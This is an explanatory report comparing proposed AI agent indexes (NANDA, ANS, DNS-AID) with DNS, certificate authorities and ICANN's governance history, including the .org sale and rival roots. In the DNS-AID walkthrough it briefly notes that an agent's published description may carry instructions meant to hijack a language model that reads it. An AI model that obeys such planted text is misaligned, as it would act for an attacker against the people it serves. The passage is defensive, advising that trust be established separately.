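# ICANN and certificate authority governance as precedents for an AI agent index

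## What is an agent index, and why compare it with domain names and certificates?

An agent index is a shared lookup service that takes an AI agent's name or description and returns its address, its cryptographic keys and signed claims about it. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a company with little supervision, such as ordering supplies, booking travel or signing contracts. Much of that work involves dealing with an agent that somebody else runs, so an agent first has to find the other agent and establish whose it is. Since 2025, university researchers, network companies and firms in the domain name business have proposed ways of doing this. Many of the proposals are modeled on domain names and web certificates or build on them.

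Websites have relied on domain names and certificates for decades. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into a network address. A certificate ties the name to a cryptographic key, so a browser can tell the real site from a machine posing as it. ICANN, a California non-profit, coordinates the top of the naming system, and organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) sign the certificates.

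*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm's payment agent that has orders to send $50,000 to the agent that handles invoices for one of the firm's suppliers. Suppose the supplier's real domain is example.org. The payment agent has a web address and a valid certificate, and it must decide whether the agent at that address belongs to the supplier or to a thief who has registered a similar name.

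### One domain lookup

The supplier is the registrant, the party that holds the name. It registered the name through a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy. The registrar passed the order to the registry operator, the organisation that keeps the master list of names under one top-level domain (TLD) and answers lookups for it. The TLD is the last part of the name, here .org. ICANN has contracts with the registry operators of generic TLDs, such as .org, which are not tied to a country.

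When the payment agent needs the address of example.org, its computer queries a resolver, a server that an internet provider or an employer runs to do lookups for others. If the resolver has no relevant answers stored, it first queries a root server, which holds a copy of the root zone, the short file that lists the servers responsible for each TLD. The root server returns only the list of servers for .org. The resolver queries one of those, which belongs to the registry operator and returns the list of servers the supplier has chosen for example.org. The resolver then gets the address from one of the supplier's servers. It stores each answer for a period that the record's publisher sets, so most lookups never reach the root.

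Someone could give a false answer at each of these stops. The resolver's operator can send its own users anywhere. Whoever controls the root zone could point all of .org to other servers, and the registry operator could do the same to example.org alone, or delete it. The registrar can change the supplier's entry because the registry operator takes instructions from it. A thief with the supplier's password can change the entry too. The company that hosts the supplier's DNS records can alter the last answer. An outsider on the network can forge replies because plain DNS has no signatures.

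DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS records, linked in a chain to a single key for the root zone. The signatures expose a forgery by an outsider, and one by the resolver too if the payment agent's computer checks them itself. They don't protect against the parties above the name in the DNS hierarchy. A registry operator, for example, could redirect example.org by signing a false entry with its own genuine key.

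### One secure connection

To open a public website, the owner registers a domain name and then obtains a certificate from a recognised certificate authority (CA), according to *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025). The owner creates a secret key and a matching public key, then applies to a CA. In the most common check, domain validation (DV), the CA gives the owner a random value to place in the domain's DNS records or on its website. If the CA finds the value there, it signs a certificate that binds the domain name to the public key.

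When the payment agent connects, the supplier's server presents this certificate and signs part of the exchange with the secret key, which proves that the server holds the key and has not just copied the certificate. The payment agent's software checks the name and dates on the certificate, then follows the chain of signatures. Usually an intermediate key signed the site's certificate, and the CA's root key signed the intermediate's certificate. The chain has to end at a CA in the root store, the list of CAs that a browser or operating system trusts.

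A corrupt or hacked registry operator for .org can do harm under .org, but a corrupt or hacked CA can sign a certificate for almost any name on the web, because root stores seldom limit a CA to particular domains. The maker of the root store decides which CAs count, and could admit a bad one or remove a good one. A thief who steals the supplier's secret key can pose as the supplier. The certificate system also inherits the faults of the naming system, because domain validation relies on DNS. Anyone who can falsify the DNS answers at the moment of the check can obtain a genuine certificate for somebody else's name.

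The payment agent can also reach the thief even when both lookups work correctly, because a DV certificate proves control of a domain name, and the thief controls the look-alike domain.

### Three designs for agents

The most ambitious plan came from a group around the MIT Media Lab. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) expect trillions of agents, some changing address every few seconds, and argue that DNS cannot keep up because its updates take minutes to hours. They estimate that DNS now handles 10 billion lookups a day. In *DNS-Centric Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, Williams (2026), who works for the DNS company Infoblox, puts the figure at about 500 trillion, with over 90% answered from cache. These estimates differ by a factor of 50,000, so lookup volume is poor evidence that DNS is near a limit. The MIT group's argument about update rates is stronger,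 and their NANDA Index deals with frequent updates by storing as little as possible.

The index keeps a record called AgentAddr for each agent. It contains an identifier, a readable name, up to three web addresses, an expiry time and the index's signature. One web address leads to AgentFacts, a longer document on the agent's site that lists the agent's capabilities, current network addresses and any audits. An optional second address leads to a copy on a neutral server, so that the agent's owner cannot see who requests it. The third, also optional, leads to a routing service that picks a suitable machine at the time of the request. Outside issuers such as companies or certification bodies sign the claims in AgentFacts. Because AgentFacts holds the network addresses, the agent's owner can publish new ones, valid for hours or minutes, without updating the index.

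The signatures give the index operator and the issuers the two kinds of power described above. The operator could point a name at the wrong document, as a registry operator can, and an issuer could vouch for something false, as a CA can. Each client chooses which issuers to accept, so it must keep its own root store or borrow one.

Some of the design's numbers are targets. Raskar and colleagues limit a record to 120 bytes, but in their printed example the identifier, name and first web address take up 130 characters of plain text, not counting the signature. They also mark private lookup and sub-second switching between addresses as only partly specified.

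By July 2026 the plan had narrowed. In *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026), clients go straight to DNS if an organisation publishes its agents there. The index now serves organisations that cannot publish there, such as a bakery that owns a domain but leaves its website to a hosting firm. The registry checks a proof file on the bakery's site and records a revocable link from orders@moon-bakery.example to a description of the agent on another company's server. Clients pick their own registry, and the draft requires no single root. The protocol omits the "global switchboard" of Raskar, Sharaf and Chari's earlier work.

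The Agent Name Service (ANS) of Courtney and colleagues instead builds on domain names. An agent's name is a version number followed by a domain, as in ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, much as a CA does, and arranges two certificates. A public CA issues an ordinary certificate for the domain, and a private CA issues one for that version of the software, because the rules for public CAs forbid ANS names. The registration authority then records the registration in a public append-only log. Every change to the code requires a new version number and a new registration.

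The client chooses one of three levels of verification. At Bronze, it checks the ordinary certificate. At Silver, it also checks the certificate against a fingerprint that the supplier publishes in DNSSEC-signed records, a technique known as DANE. At Gold, it does both checks and confirms that the registration is in the log.

This alone would not have saved the $50,000. A thief who owns a look-alike domain can register an agent under it and pass all three levels, because every check concerns a domain the thief really controls. Registrants can choose whether to provide evidence of legal identity, such as a certificate that names the organisation or a standard company identifier. The payment agent is safe only if it already knows the supplier's correct domain or requires that evidence. The log also proves only which software version the supplier declared, and Courtney and colleagues leave proof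 of what is actually running to future work.

DNS-AID, described in *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026), needs no new registry. It places agent records directly in DNS using SVCB, an existing record type that can carry an address, a port and a protocol in one reply. It adds fields such as the location of a file describing what the agent can do, and a digest of that file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An organisation can also advertise a list of its agents at a fixed label, _index._agents, in front of its domain.

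### One agent lookup, step by step

Say that the payment agent knows the supplier's domain but not which of its agents handles invoices. Under DNS-AID it proceeds as follows.

1. It asks for the record at _index._agents.example.org. The resolver goes through the root zone, the registry operator for .org and the supplier's own DNS servers, exactly as for a website, and comes back with the location of the supplier's list.
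2. It asks DNS for the fingerprint of that server's certificate and compares the two. If the supplier has published no fingerprint, the usual fallback is the ordinary check against the root store.
3. It downloads the list and picks the invoicing agent. Mozley and colleagues leave the format of the list to others.
4. It looks up the invoicing agent's own record, which gives the address and the protocol, and checks the certificate again. It fetches the description of the agent and must refuse it if the digest does not match.
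5. It connects, and remembers the agent's name, so that next time it can skip the list.

| | Domain lookup | Secure connection | Agent lookup through DNS-AID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted in advance | Root zone | Root store | Usually both |
| Next in the chain | Registry operator for .org | The CA that signed | Registry operator for .org, then the supplier's DNS servers |
| Result | The site's address | The site's public key | A list of agents, then one agent's address, protocol and description |
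| Who could mislead | Resolver, root zone, registry operator, registrar, DNS host | Any CA in the root store, the maker of the store, a key thief | All of these, and whoever writes the list or the description |
| Still unproved | Who holds the name | Who is behind the name | Who is behind the name, and how the agent will behave |

Looking up an agent largely means doing the two web lookups twice, with a new risk at the end. A language model may read the agent's description, which can contain instructions meant to hijack it. Mozley and colleagues therefore tell clients to treat DNS-AID as a verified way to carry information about an agent and to look elsewhere for reasons to trust it.

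All of this assumes that the payment agent starts with a name. Finding an agent from a description ("someone who sells flour in Lyon") is a search problem, and all three designs in their 2026 form leave it to outside services. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held a meeting in Vienna on forming a working group. At that meeting, Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable and wanted the work confined to a single organisation. The IETF later approved a charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), for a working group on how clients discover the public properties of AI resources. Charles Eckel, reviewing a draft of that charter for the IETF (2026), was glad that it left out stable identifiers for agents and most of trust management.

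There is no standard yet. Courtney and colleagues filed ANS as an individual draft, outside any working group, and such drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Competing proposals are still appearing. In June 2026, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues at Verisign, the registry operator for .com, proposed two new DNS record types in *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)*.

### Why proponents invoke ICANN

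Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) appeal to ICANN most explicitly in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, a survey of five agent registries. Several of its authors also designed one of the five, the NANDA Index. They write that ICANN let the internet grow "through neutral governance and open standards", and they propose a NANDA Index at MIT as a neutral switchboard under a consortium. They worry that a single vendor will otherwise own the directory that everyone's agents depend on.

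That worry is reasonable, but the history supports it less than the sentence suggests. The survey doesn't discuss how ICANN became neutral, or whether it is. DNS dates from 1983 and ICANN from 1998, so the naming system had been growing for fifteen years before the organization said to have enabled it existed.

The NANDA survey proposes imitating ICANN, but Williams wants ICANN and the other institutions that already govern domain names to cover agents too, with their existing registrars, dispute procedures and abuse reporting. He warns that commercial agent registries could set opaque rules or sell prominence to inferior agents. Courtney and colleagues use certificate governance as their model. They imagine many registration authorities under a body like the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers agree on the rules for certificates.

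Each of these appeals treats the older system as a success worth copying, and each depends on how that system behaved when someone had a reason to abuse it. Who should control an agent index? How do roots of trust (the keys and lists that software accepts without further proof) fail in practice? How can such a system resist capture, where a body meant to serve everyone comes under the control of a party with a stake in its decisions?

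## Who controls the DNS root, and who holds them to account?

ICANN inherited the root zone from Jon Postel, who began keeping the lists of names and numbers for the internet's forerunner in the 1970s, as a graduate student in Los Angeles. He took the job with him to the University of Southern California, where it became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Postel decided which TLDs existed and chose who ran the country ones, such as .uk. The US Defense Department paid for the work through research contracts, but no statute covered it.

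Network Solutions, a company that Verisign later bought, kept the master copy of the root zone on its "A" root server, and the twelve other root servers copied the file from there. The company also had a monopoly on registering names under .com, and from 1995 it could charge $50 a year for each one. In 1997 a firm asked Network Solutions to add about 530 new TLDs to the root. Network Solutions replied that it took such orders only from IANA, but IANA denied having any authority over the company. The National Science Foundation, which held the contract with Network Solutions, then told it not to add any new TLDs, and it complied.

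### The redirection of January 1998

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed a group of root server operators and asked them to copy the root zone from his machine instead of the A server. His file was identical, so users noticed nothing. The change mattered because whoever runs the master copy can add or remove top-level domains. Domain Mondo's *The Day Jon Postel Freed Internet Root* (2015) and the Internet Hall of Fame both give the number of servers as eight, but Tech Monitor reported five at the time. A second Tech Monitor report dates the start to 23 January.

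Postel told the press that this was a test. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, published the messages Postel had sent him, and the order to the operators doesn't mention a test. It describes a "small step" towards IANA editing and publishing the root zone itself. Simon also has a taped interview in which Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, recalls that Postel suggested the word "test" to save face.

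*Jon Postel's papers* (Carpenter, 2025) reproduces and comments on a message from John Gilmore, who was helping to launch seven new TLDs. Gilmore describes Postel's move as a precaution, saying Postel feared that Network Solutions would protect its monopoly by refusing to load the new TLDs. Gilmore had a stake in the matter, and Simon knew of no document showing that the company was about to defy IANA.

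*History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) quotes an Associated Press report in which Becky Burr of the US Commerce Department complained that Postel had acted "without consultation with the United States government". Magaziner telephoned Postel and the university's lawyers and told Postel to reverse the change. According to Gilmore, Magaziner threatened that Postel would never work on the internet again. Magaziner later spoke of possible criminal charges, though it is unclear under which law. On 3 February Postel told the operators to go back to the A server.

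The root server operators could copy the root zone from anyone they trusted, and Postel had the trust of most of the operators he asked. But his office depended on government contracts, which probably gave Magaziner more leverage than any statute did.

### ICANN and the end of the US contract

The Commerce Department published a draft plan for the naming system two days after Postel's email. In June, the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published the final version, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), known as the White Paper. The White Paper called for a private non-profit corporation based in the United States, with an international board representing registries, registrars, engineers, internet providers and users. Government officials could advise but not vote. NTIA repeatedly warned against capture, and suggested publishing reasons for decisions and requiring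 supermajority votes to prevent it. The White Paper had no legal force, but the government promised to recognise a body that fitted the description.

Postel and his lawyer wrote ICANN's bylaws in private. They wanted a first board of respected outsiders who had taken no part in the disputes over domain names, with Postel as chief technical officer to supply the expertise. He died on 16 October 1998, while ICANN was still being set up. His death left ICANN with a board that had little experience of the subject and without the person whom most engineers trusted.

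ICANN's authority came from agreements with the US Commerce Department, which could have chosen another body. The department's NTIA also approved each change to the root zone and put the IANA work out to tender. In March 2012 it rejected every bid, including ICANN's, and ICANN won the contract only on its second attempt. Other governments had long objected to one country having this power. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016.

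ICANN moved the IANA work to an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), under a separate contract, so it can give the work to someone else if a community review finds that PTI has failed. For the IETF, the standards body, IANA maintains the lists of technical codes that internet software relies on. *ICANN and the IETF* (Huberman, 2026), an ICANN publication, explains that IETF policy governs these lists and that IANA reports each month on whether it has met agreed service levels. The IETF can leave more simply, by giving six months' notice under an agreement from 2000.

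### How a change reaches the root

Suppose the registry operator for .org wants to replace one of the servers that answer for .org.

1. **The registry operator sends a request to PTI.** In IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process*, staff first check that the request is complete and then test it. The automatic checks in ICANN's *Processing Root Zone Management Change Requests*, an older staff procedure, cover the number of servers, whether they sit on different networks and whether they give the same answers. PTI also asks the TLD's registered contacts to confirm. It can refuse if the request fails a test or if it doubts that the sender speaks for the TLD. It looks much harder at a request to hand a whole TLD to a new operator.

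2. **PTI sends the change to Verisign.** Until 2016 the US government stood between the two. ICANN's *Simplified Flow Chart for Registry Changes at IANA* shows IANA sending each change to NTIA, which had to confirm that IANA had followed the process before Verisign acted. NTIA could therefore block a change by doing nothing. The 2016 transition removed this step and gave nobody else the veto.

3. **Verisign publishes the new root zone.** PTI supplies change requests, but Verisign keeps the actual database, as David Conrad, signing himself drc (2024), points out. Verisign signs the file with a DNSSEC key that PTI has to approve afresh every three months, at a filmed ceremony with outside witnesses. Verisign could refuse to publish, but its contract with ICANN obliges it to carry out PTI's requests. It is also the registry operator for .com, so the company with the most valuable TLD still keeps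 the master copy, as in 1998.

4. **The root server operators copy it.** Twelve organisations run the thirteen root servers, among them universities, companies, NASA and the US Army. Any of them could decline to load a new file. John Levine (2024), who sits on ICANN's security committee, and Conrad agree that neither ICANN nor Verisign has the authority to remove an operator. Levine adds that ICANN's advisers proposed a process for this in 2018 and that nothing had come of it six years later. In the same month the copy run by the network company Cogent fell several days behind the others.

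One operator's refusal would have little effect, because resolvers can use another root server. A joint refusal could split the network, as people feared in 1998. DNSSEC has since made it harder for an operator to alter the root zone file. The root zone's referral to the .org servers is unsigned, but the entry used to verify .org's key is signed. If an operator sent users to false .org servers, a resolver that checks signatures would reject those servers' answers.

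These steps protect against mistakes and outsiders better than against ICANN itself. If PTI and Verisign both carried out a wrongful instruction, no one else would have to approve it first, and the root server operators would have to decide for themselves whether to load the resulting root zone.

### The tools for holding ICANN to account

The communities that depend on ICANN demanded stronger powers over it in return for the US government giving up its oversight. ICANN wrote those powers into its bylaws in 2016.

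The Independent Review Process is a form of arbitration. Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask a panel, normally of three arbitrators, to rule that the decision broke ICANN's articles or bylaws. The first ruling, in 2010, was about .xxx, a TLD for pornography. A majority of the panel found against ICANN, but all three arbitrators held that the ruling was only advisory. ICANN's board accepted the result anyway and approved .xxx the next year. Since 2016 the bylaws have made rulings binding. A panel still judges whether ICANN followed its own rules, and it usually sends the decision back to the board. Each side generally pays its own lawyers, so the process suits individual users less well than companies with a valuable name at stake, such as Amazon in its fight for .amazon.

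The Empowered Community is a legal body that can enforce its rights in California's courts. Its five members are the groups within ICANN that represent the address registries, the country-code TLDs, the generic TLDs, governments and individual internet users. The community needs the support of four members to reject a budget or recall the whole board, and three to reject an ordinary change to the bylaws. In each case, no more than one member may object. The most important bylaws cannot change without the community's consent. If the community rejects a budget, ICANN continues on a caretaker budget, so the vote doesn't shut down the root.

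These powers are strong on paper but hard to use. A petition needs one group's approval within 21 days and then the support of the others. The community cannot veto individual business decisions, apart from a few such as the sale of most of ICANN's assets. If it dislikes a contract ICANN has signed, it can start a review or remove directors.

Governments advise the board through their own committee. The board needs a 60% vote to reject their advice and must then look for a compromise, but only if no government formally objected to the advice. If the talks fail, the board's decision stands. Governments lose their vote in the Empowered Community when it challenges a board decision based on their advice.

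### The elections of 2000

ICANN once let the public elect some of its directors. In October 2000, anyone who had signed up as an "At-Large" member could vote online for five, one for each region of the world. About 76,000 people completed registration and 34,000 voted. The winners included Karl Auerbach, an American engineer and persistent critic of ICANN, and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for a German hackers' club.

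ICANN's management concluded that electing directors by public vote was unworkable. There was no register of internet users, and an organised group could sign up its supporters. Turnout was also very uneven, with only about 130 votes cast in Africa. These problems were real, and they would be worse for an index of AI agents if one person could run thousands of agents. But the elections produced directors whom management did not control. One of them, Auerbach, had to sue ICANN in a California court to see its corporate records without restrictions, and he won in 2002.

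That February, ICANN's chief executive proposed replacing the elections. The Slashdot submission *ICANN CEO Proposes Radical Changes* predicted a body made up solely of governments and corporations. The elected directors left the following year, and ICANN dropped the vote, which had been unreliable. A nominating committee drawn from ICANN's own groups now picks eight of the sixteen voting directors, and since 2010 the user groups have chosen one. The White Paper had listed users alongside registries and registrars as interests to be represented.

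### The sale of .org

The .org registry belongs to Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit whose parent is the Internet Society, a charity that supports internet standards and access. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*) to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. Under the deal, PIR would become a profit-making company and take on a $360 million debt, nearly four times its annual revenue of about $95 million.

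Four months earlier, ICANN had lifted the limits on .org prices, although almost all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. Charities now feared that a private owner would raise fees, sell data on registrants or take down sites under pressure. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos, which added to their concerns.

PIR's contract with ICANN required it to get ICANN's written approval for a change of control, and ICANN could refuse on reasonable grounds. Yet ICANN at first said it "does not have the authority" to act, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*. Between December and April, ICANN sent PIR three rounds of questions, and the two sides extended the deadline five times.

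Ethos offered binding commitments to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to policy on censorship and user data. However, PIR's board would have had to approve the council's members, and ICANN's board thought the council could "become captured". ICANN's board also objected that ICANN would have to enforce promises that PIR's non-profit status had so far made unnecessary.

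California's attorney general supervises charities in the state, including ICANN. He subpoenaed ICANN in January 2020. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale of PIR to Ethos, argued that ICANN's founding documents required this, and promised "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. On 30 April the board refused to approve the sale. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives as reasons the debt, Ethos's lack of experience, its undisclosed investors and the loss of PIR's public mission.

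Reactions to ICANN's rejection of the .ORG sale were mixed. CircleID's *ICANN Board Rejects the Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital* (2020) reports that the Internet Society's chief executive complained that ICANN had been slow and had overstepped its role. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and a former chair of ICANN, had supported the sale, and ICANN's chair at the time, Botterman, had to explain the refusal to him in a letter, *Ethos/PIR decision* (2020).

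The board said the attorney general's letter was one factor but did not determine the outcome. It had good reason to play the letter down, since PIR could have challenged a refusal made only to please an official. Some evidence supports the board's account, as it had sent PIR critical questions on 3 April, before the letter arrived, and had received more than 30 other letters about the sale. Still, of all the objectors, only the attorney general could take ICANN to court for betraying its charitable purpose, and the board refused approval fifteen days after his letter. The approval clause gave ICANN the power to refuse, and public protest made the sale a political matter, but the attorney general probably decided the outcome by making approval riskier than refusal.

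None of the tools created in 2016 stopped the sale. The Empowered Community had no vote on it. A review could have come only after a decision, and reviews can be slow. The registrar Namecheap challenged the lifting of the price limits in February 2020, and a panel did not rule until December 2022. It found that ICANN had broken its own rules on openness but did not restore the limits. McCormac (2020), in *Sale of .ORG REJECTED*, argued that the US government's departure had made an approach like Ethos's inevitable. That is hard to prove, but the strongest outside check on ICANN came from another American government, that of California, which had this power only because ICANN is a charity based there.

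### A commons or a captured regulator?

Admirers see ICANN as proof that the people who depend on a shared resource can govern it without a state. The standard tests for such institutions come from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found, among other things, that lasting institutions let the people affected help make the rules, monitor whoever is in charge and settle disputes cheaply. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, recommends her principles for AI governance as a way to balance autonomy with accountability.

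Root operations do well on these tests. The tasks are narrow, PTI publishes its performance, and engineers can see within hours if the root zone is wrong. The root has also kept working through the death of its founder, years of political argument and the end of US oversight.

ICANN's record is worse on decisions about money and rights. Froomkin and Lemley (2001) objected to handing public policy questions to a mostly private body. ICANN's first structure for domain name policy had seven constituencies. None gave individual registrants voting membership, while one company could belong to as many as four. Registries and registrars still supply most of ICANN's income through fees. They also make up one of the two houses in the council that writes policy for generic TLDs, and most proposals need a majority in both. Gilmore calls ICANN "corrupt, bloated and self-serving", though he lost a business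 fight over these rules. The .org refusal also suggests that the industry does not always get its way.

The critics are right about ICANN's structure. The companies it regulates fund it and can block much of its policy, while the public lost its elected directors after one election. The admirers' best evidence comes from ICANN's technical work, where it has little discretion and others can check the result. An agent index that only recorded names and keys could copy that part of the model. If its operator also set prices, judged who was trustworthy or approved sales, it would need stronger outside oversight than ICANN's community has provided.

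## Does a namespace need a single root?

Competing roots are another possible check on ICANN. Whoever runs a resolver chooses which root servers it queries, so people who dislike ICANN's decisions could use a different root, but almost everyone uses the one ICANN coordinates. Engineers and economists have argued since the 1990s about whether the internet needs a single root, and an agent index raises the same question.

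### The argument for one root

The standard defence of a single root is RFC 2826, *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root*. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that advises on the internet's technical design, published it in 2000.

1. Two parties can communicate only if they use the same symbols and give them the same meaning. On a public network they may never have met, so the meaning of a name cannot depend on context. People put names in links and pass them on, and a name must mean the same thing to whoever receives it.
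2. Each domain name must therefore have only one set of records at any one time.
3. DNS names have levels, and no level can contain duplicates. DNS prevents duplicates by giving every domain a single maintainer. The root is a domain too, so it also needs one.
4. DNS software cannot handle disagreement between maintainers. It has no means of discovering conflicting versions of a name and choosing between them, so it accepts the first matching answer.
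5. Rival maintainers could share a domain if they agreed on a rule in advance. One could take the names with an odd number of characters and the other those with an even number. But that rule would turn their two sets of names into a single namespace again.

The board concludes that a second public root is "not technically feasible".

Suppose the supplier registers invoices.agent under one root, and a thief registers invoices.agent under another. The supplier prints the name on its bills. The payment agent's resolver uses the thief's root, which refers it to .agent servers that return the thief's address. Every server has answered correctly from its own records, so the resolver detects no error. DNSSEC doesn't help if the resolver trusts the key of the thief's root, because the thief's records can carry valid signatures.

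The board also points out that resolvers find the root servers from a manually installed list. The list has no expiry date and is often years old, so it would be hard to make every resolver abandon a malicious root server. That is a good reason to change the set of root servers rarely, but it doesn't show that there can be only one root.

### The argument for rivals

Mueller (2001), in *Competing DNS Roots*, replied that several public roots already existed and ran the same protocol and software as ICANN's. Bortzmeyer, a French DNS engineer, similarly argues in *RFC 2826 : IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2006) that the DNS specifications describe a tree of names but leave open whether there can be more than one. Mueller sees the question as how much incompatibility people will accept in return for more choice, which depends on what the rival puts in its root zone.

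| The rival's root zone | What ICANN's users can reach | What the rival's users can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The same TLDs as ICANN's | Every name | Every name |
| ICANN's TLDs and some extra ones | Every name except those under the extra TLDs | Every name |
| A TLD that ICANN has given to somebody else | ICANN's version of the name | The rival's version |

Only a conflicting TLD sends people to the wrong place. Mueller found that ICANN's rivals had always added TLDs and had never assigned one that ICANN already used. He attributes this to network effects, which make a name more valuable as more people can use it. A rival that broke .com would lose its customers, so rivals copied ICANN's root zone and added to it.

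Mueller also argues that competition from rival roots keeps ICANN's conduct in check. Network effects favour the established root so heavily that a rival could threaten it only if ICANN were doing something seriously wrong, which he thought it was. In 2000 ICANN charged each applicant for a new TLD a non-refundable $50,000. It received applications from 43 organisations for nearly 300 names, and approved seven. Some of the disappointed applicants already ran alternative roots, and others later started one. The Internet Governance Project, a research group Mueller co-founded, later wrote that the controversy faded as ICANN added TLDs.

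Mueller is right that the board presented a policy choice as a technical fact. His argument that competing roots would discipline ICANN is weaker. He cites an estimate that only 0.3% of the world's name servers pointed to alternative roots in mid-2000, so ICANN could easily ignore them. It did not open the root to large numbers of new TLDs until its 2012 round. According to an essay published by CircleID, competing roots have caused no demonstrable problems, but they had so few users that they could hardly have caused many.

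Network effects also restrain the rivals more than they restrain ICANN. A rival can avoid every TLD in ICANN's root, but ICANN can later add a TLD that the rival already sells.

### What became of the rivals

ICANN created a .biz domain when one already existed in an alternative root. Karl Denninger had run the earlier .biz from 1996 until he abandoned it in 1998, and Leah Gallegos took it over in the spring of 2000. That November, ICANN gave .biz to a joint venture of NeuStar and Melbourne IT. Gallegos told Congress in February 2001 that ICANN was driving her out of business. Once ICANN's version opened later that year, two people could own the same .biz name, but nearly every resolver used ICANN's version.

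At the same meeting, ICANN's board withheld .web from an applicant because another company, Image Online Design, already ran it in an alternative root. Mueller reports that Vint Cerf argued for withholding it and won a close vote. ICANN thus respected one earlier claim and overrode another. In July 2001 it published a policy supporting a single authoritative root. The draft, *A Unique, Authoritative Root for the DNS* (2001), was meant to prompt discussion, but Mueller notes that the board never formally debated or approved the resulting policy.

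In 1996 Eugene Kashpureff founded AlterNIC, an alternative root that few resolvers used. In July 1997 he diverted visitors from InterNIC, the site where Network Solutions registered names, to AlterNIC's own site. Many resolvers at the time stored any extra records that arrived with an answer, even records about unrelated names. Kashpureff's servers included a false address for InterNIC in their answers, and the resolvers passed it on to their users. Network Solutions sued, and he later pleaded guilty to computer fraud. The users he diverted had not chosen his root. The attack worked because resolvers did not check the records they stored, and he could have carried it out without running an alternative root.

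New.net, a venture-backed company whose founders had failed to win a TLD from ICANN, launched 20 TLDs in 2001, including .shop and .travel. It tried to overcome a shortage of users with a browser plug-in and deals with internet providers. The plug-in often came bundled with other downloads, and some anti-spyware makers flagged it as unwanted. ICANN later gave .travel and .shop to other companies, and New.net disappeared.

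Volunteers, most of them in Europe, started the **Open Root Server Network** in 2002 because they wanted to depend less on a root under American control. It began with a copy of ICANN's root zone and added no TLDs. People could switch to it without losing any names, but they gained none, so most had little reason to switch. It closed in 2008, reopened in 2013 after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and closed again in 2019.

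A 2019 Russian law created a national DNS, a state-run system of resolvers and copies of DNS data that internet providers have had to use since 2021. Russians can still reach ordinary foreign names through it, but the state can change the answers and could keep the system running if Russia were cut off from the root. Mueller had suggested in 2001 that a government could set up its own root if its people communicated mostly with each other. Because providers must use it, Russia's system reaches the whole country without having had to attract users.

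**Blockchain names.** A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many computers, and several systems use one to record who owns a name. Handshake, which launched in 2020, auctions TLDs. It reserved ICANN's existing TLDs, but its designers could not know which ones ICANN would add later. Ethereum Name Service (ENS) offers names under .eth and claims to have more than 1.6 million, according to Murphy's *Blockchain crisis looming for new gTLD next round* (2025). Murphy estimates that hundreds of thousands of TLDs exist outside ICANN's root, but says it is unclear how many are in use. OXIL's *Understanding the Collision Risks* (2025) puts blockchain name registrations in the millions, against hundreds of millions in DNS, and says that few browsers support them. These systems have lasted partly because their names can also stand for cryptocurrency wallets. Wallet software looks up the names itself,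 so they are useful even if no browser recognises them.

Blockchain companies sometimes avoid conflicts over names, as Mueller would expect. In 2022 Unstoppable Domains, one of the largest sellers of blockchain domains, stopped supporting its .coin names after learning that another project, Emercoin, had used .coin for years. But none of the competing claimants to .agent has withdrawn.

### The rival versions of .agent

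Unstoppable Domains (2025) sells .agent names recorded on the Polygon blockchain. In December 2025 it announced that it would also apply to ICANN for .agent, so that the names would work in browsers and email. It claims 4.2 million registered domains across all its TLDs.

Headless Domains, a Hong Kong company, sells a different .agent on Handshake. It first gave trademark holders a period to claim names that matched their brands, as ICANN requires of new registry operators. The company's *Final Call for .agent TLD as Sunrise Ends for Trademark Holders* (2026) described .agent as "already live" during that period. On 27 April 2026 the company opened sales to everyone, first come, first served. Its *agent Launches Today* (2026) says that agents can register and renew names without human intervention, and that each name comes with a file listing the agent's capabilities and where to pay it.

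Agent Community, which wants to run .agent through ICANN, tells buyers the opposite. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that .agent "does not exist in DNS yet" and that nobody can buy a name under it. All three are right about their own systems. A customer of Unstoppable Domains and a customer of Headless Domains can each own invoices.agent, and a third owner could appear in ICANN's root. The Week's *How internet domain addresses are controlled* reports that ten companies have applied to ICANN for .agent.

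A supplier that uses one of today's .agent names would also have trouble getting a certificate. The rules for public CAs generally bar them from issuing certificates for names whose TLD is not in ICANN's root. The payment agent would need special software to find the supplier and another way to check its key.

ICANN's security committee, the SSAC (2025), warned about this kind of collision. In its example, a person who uses mywallet.example in a blockchain system types the name into an ordinary browser, which normally queries DNS. If ICANN has since added .example to the root and a criminal has registered mywallet there, the person lands on the criminal's site. The same could happen to an agent whose owner moves it to a new machine without the blockchain software.

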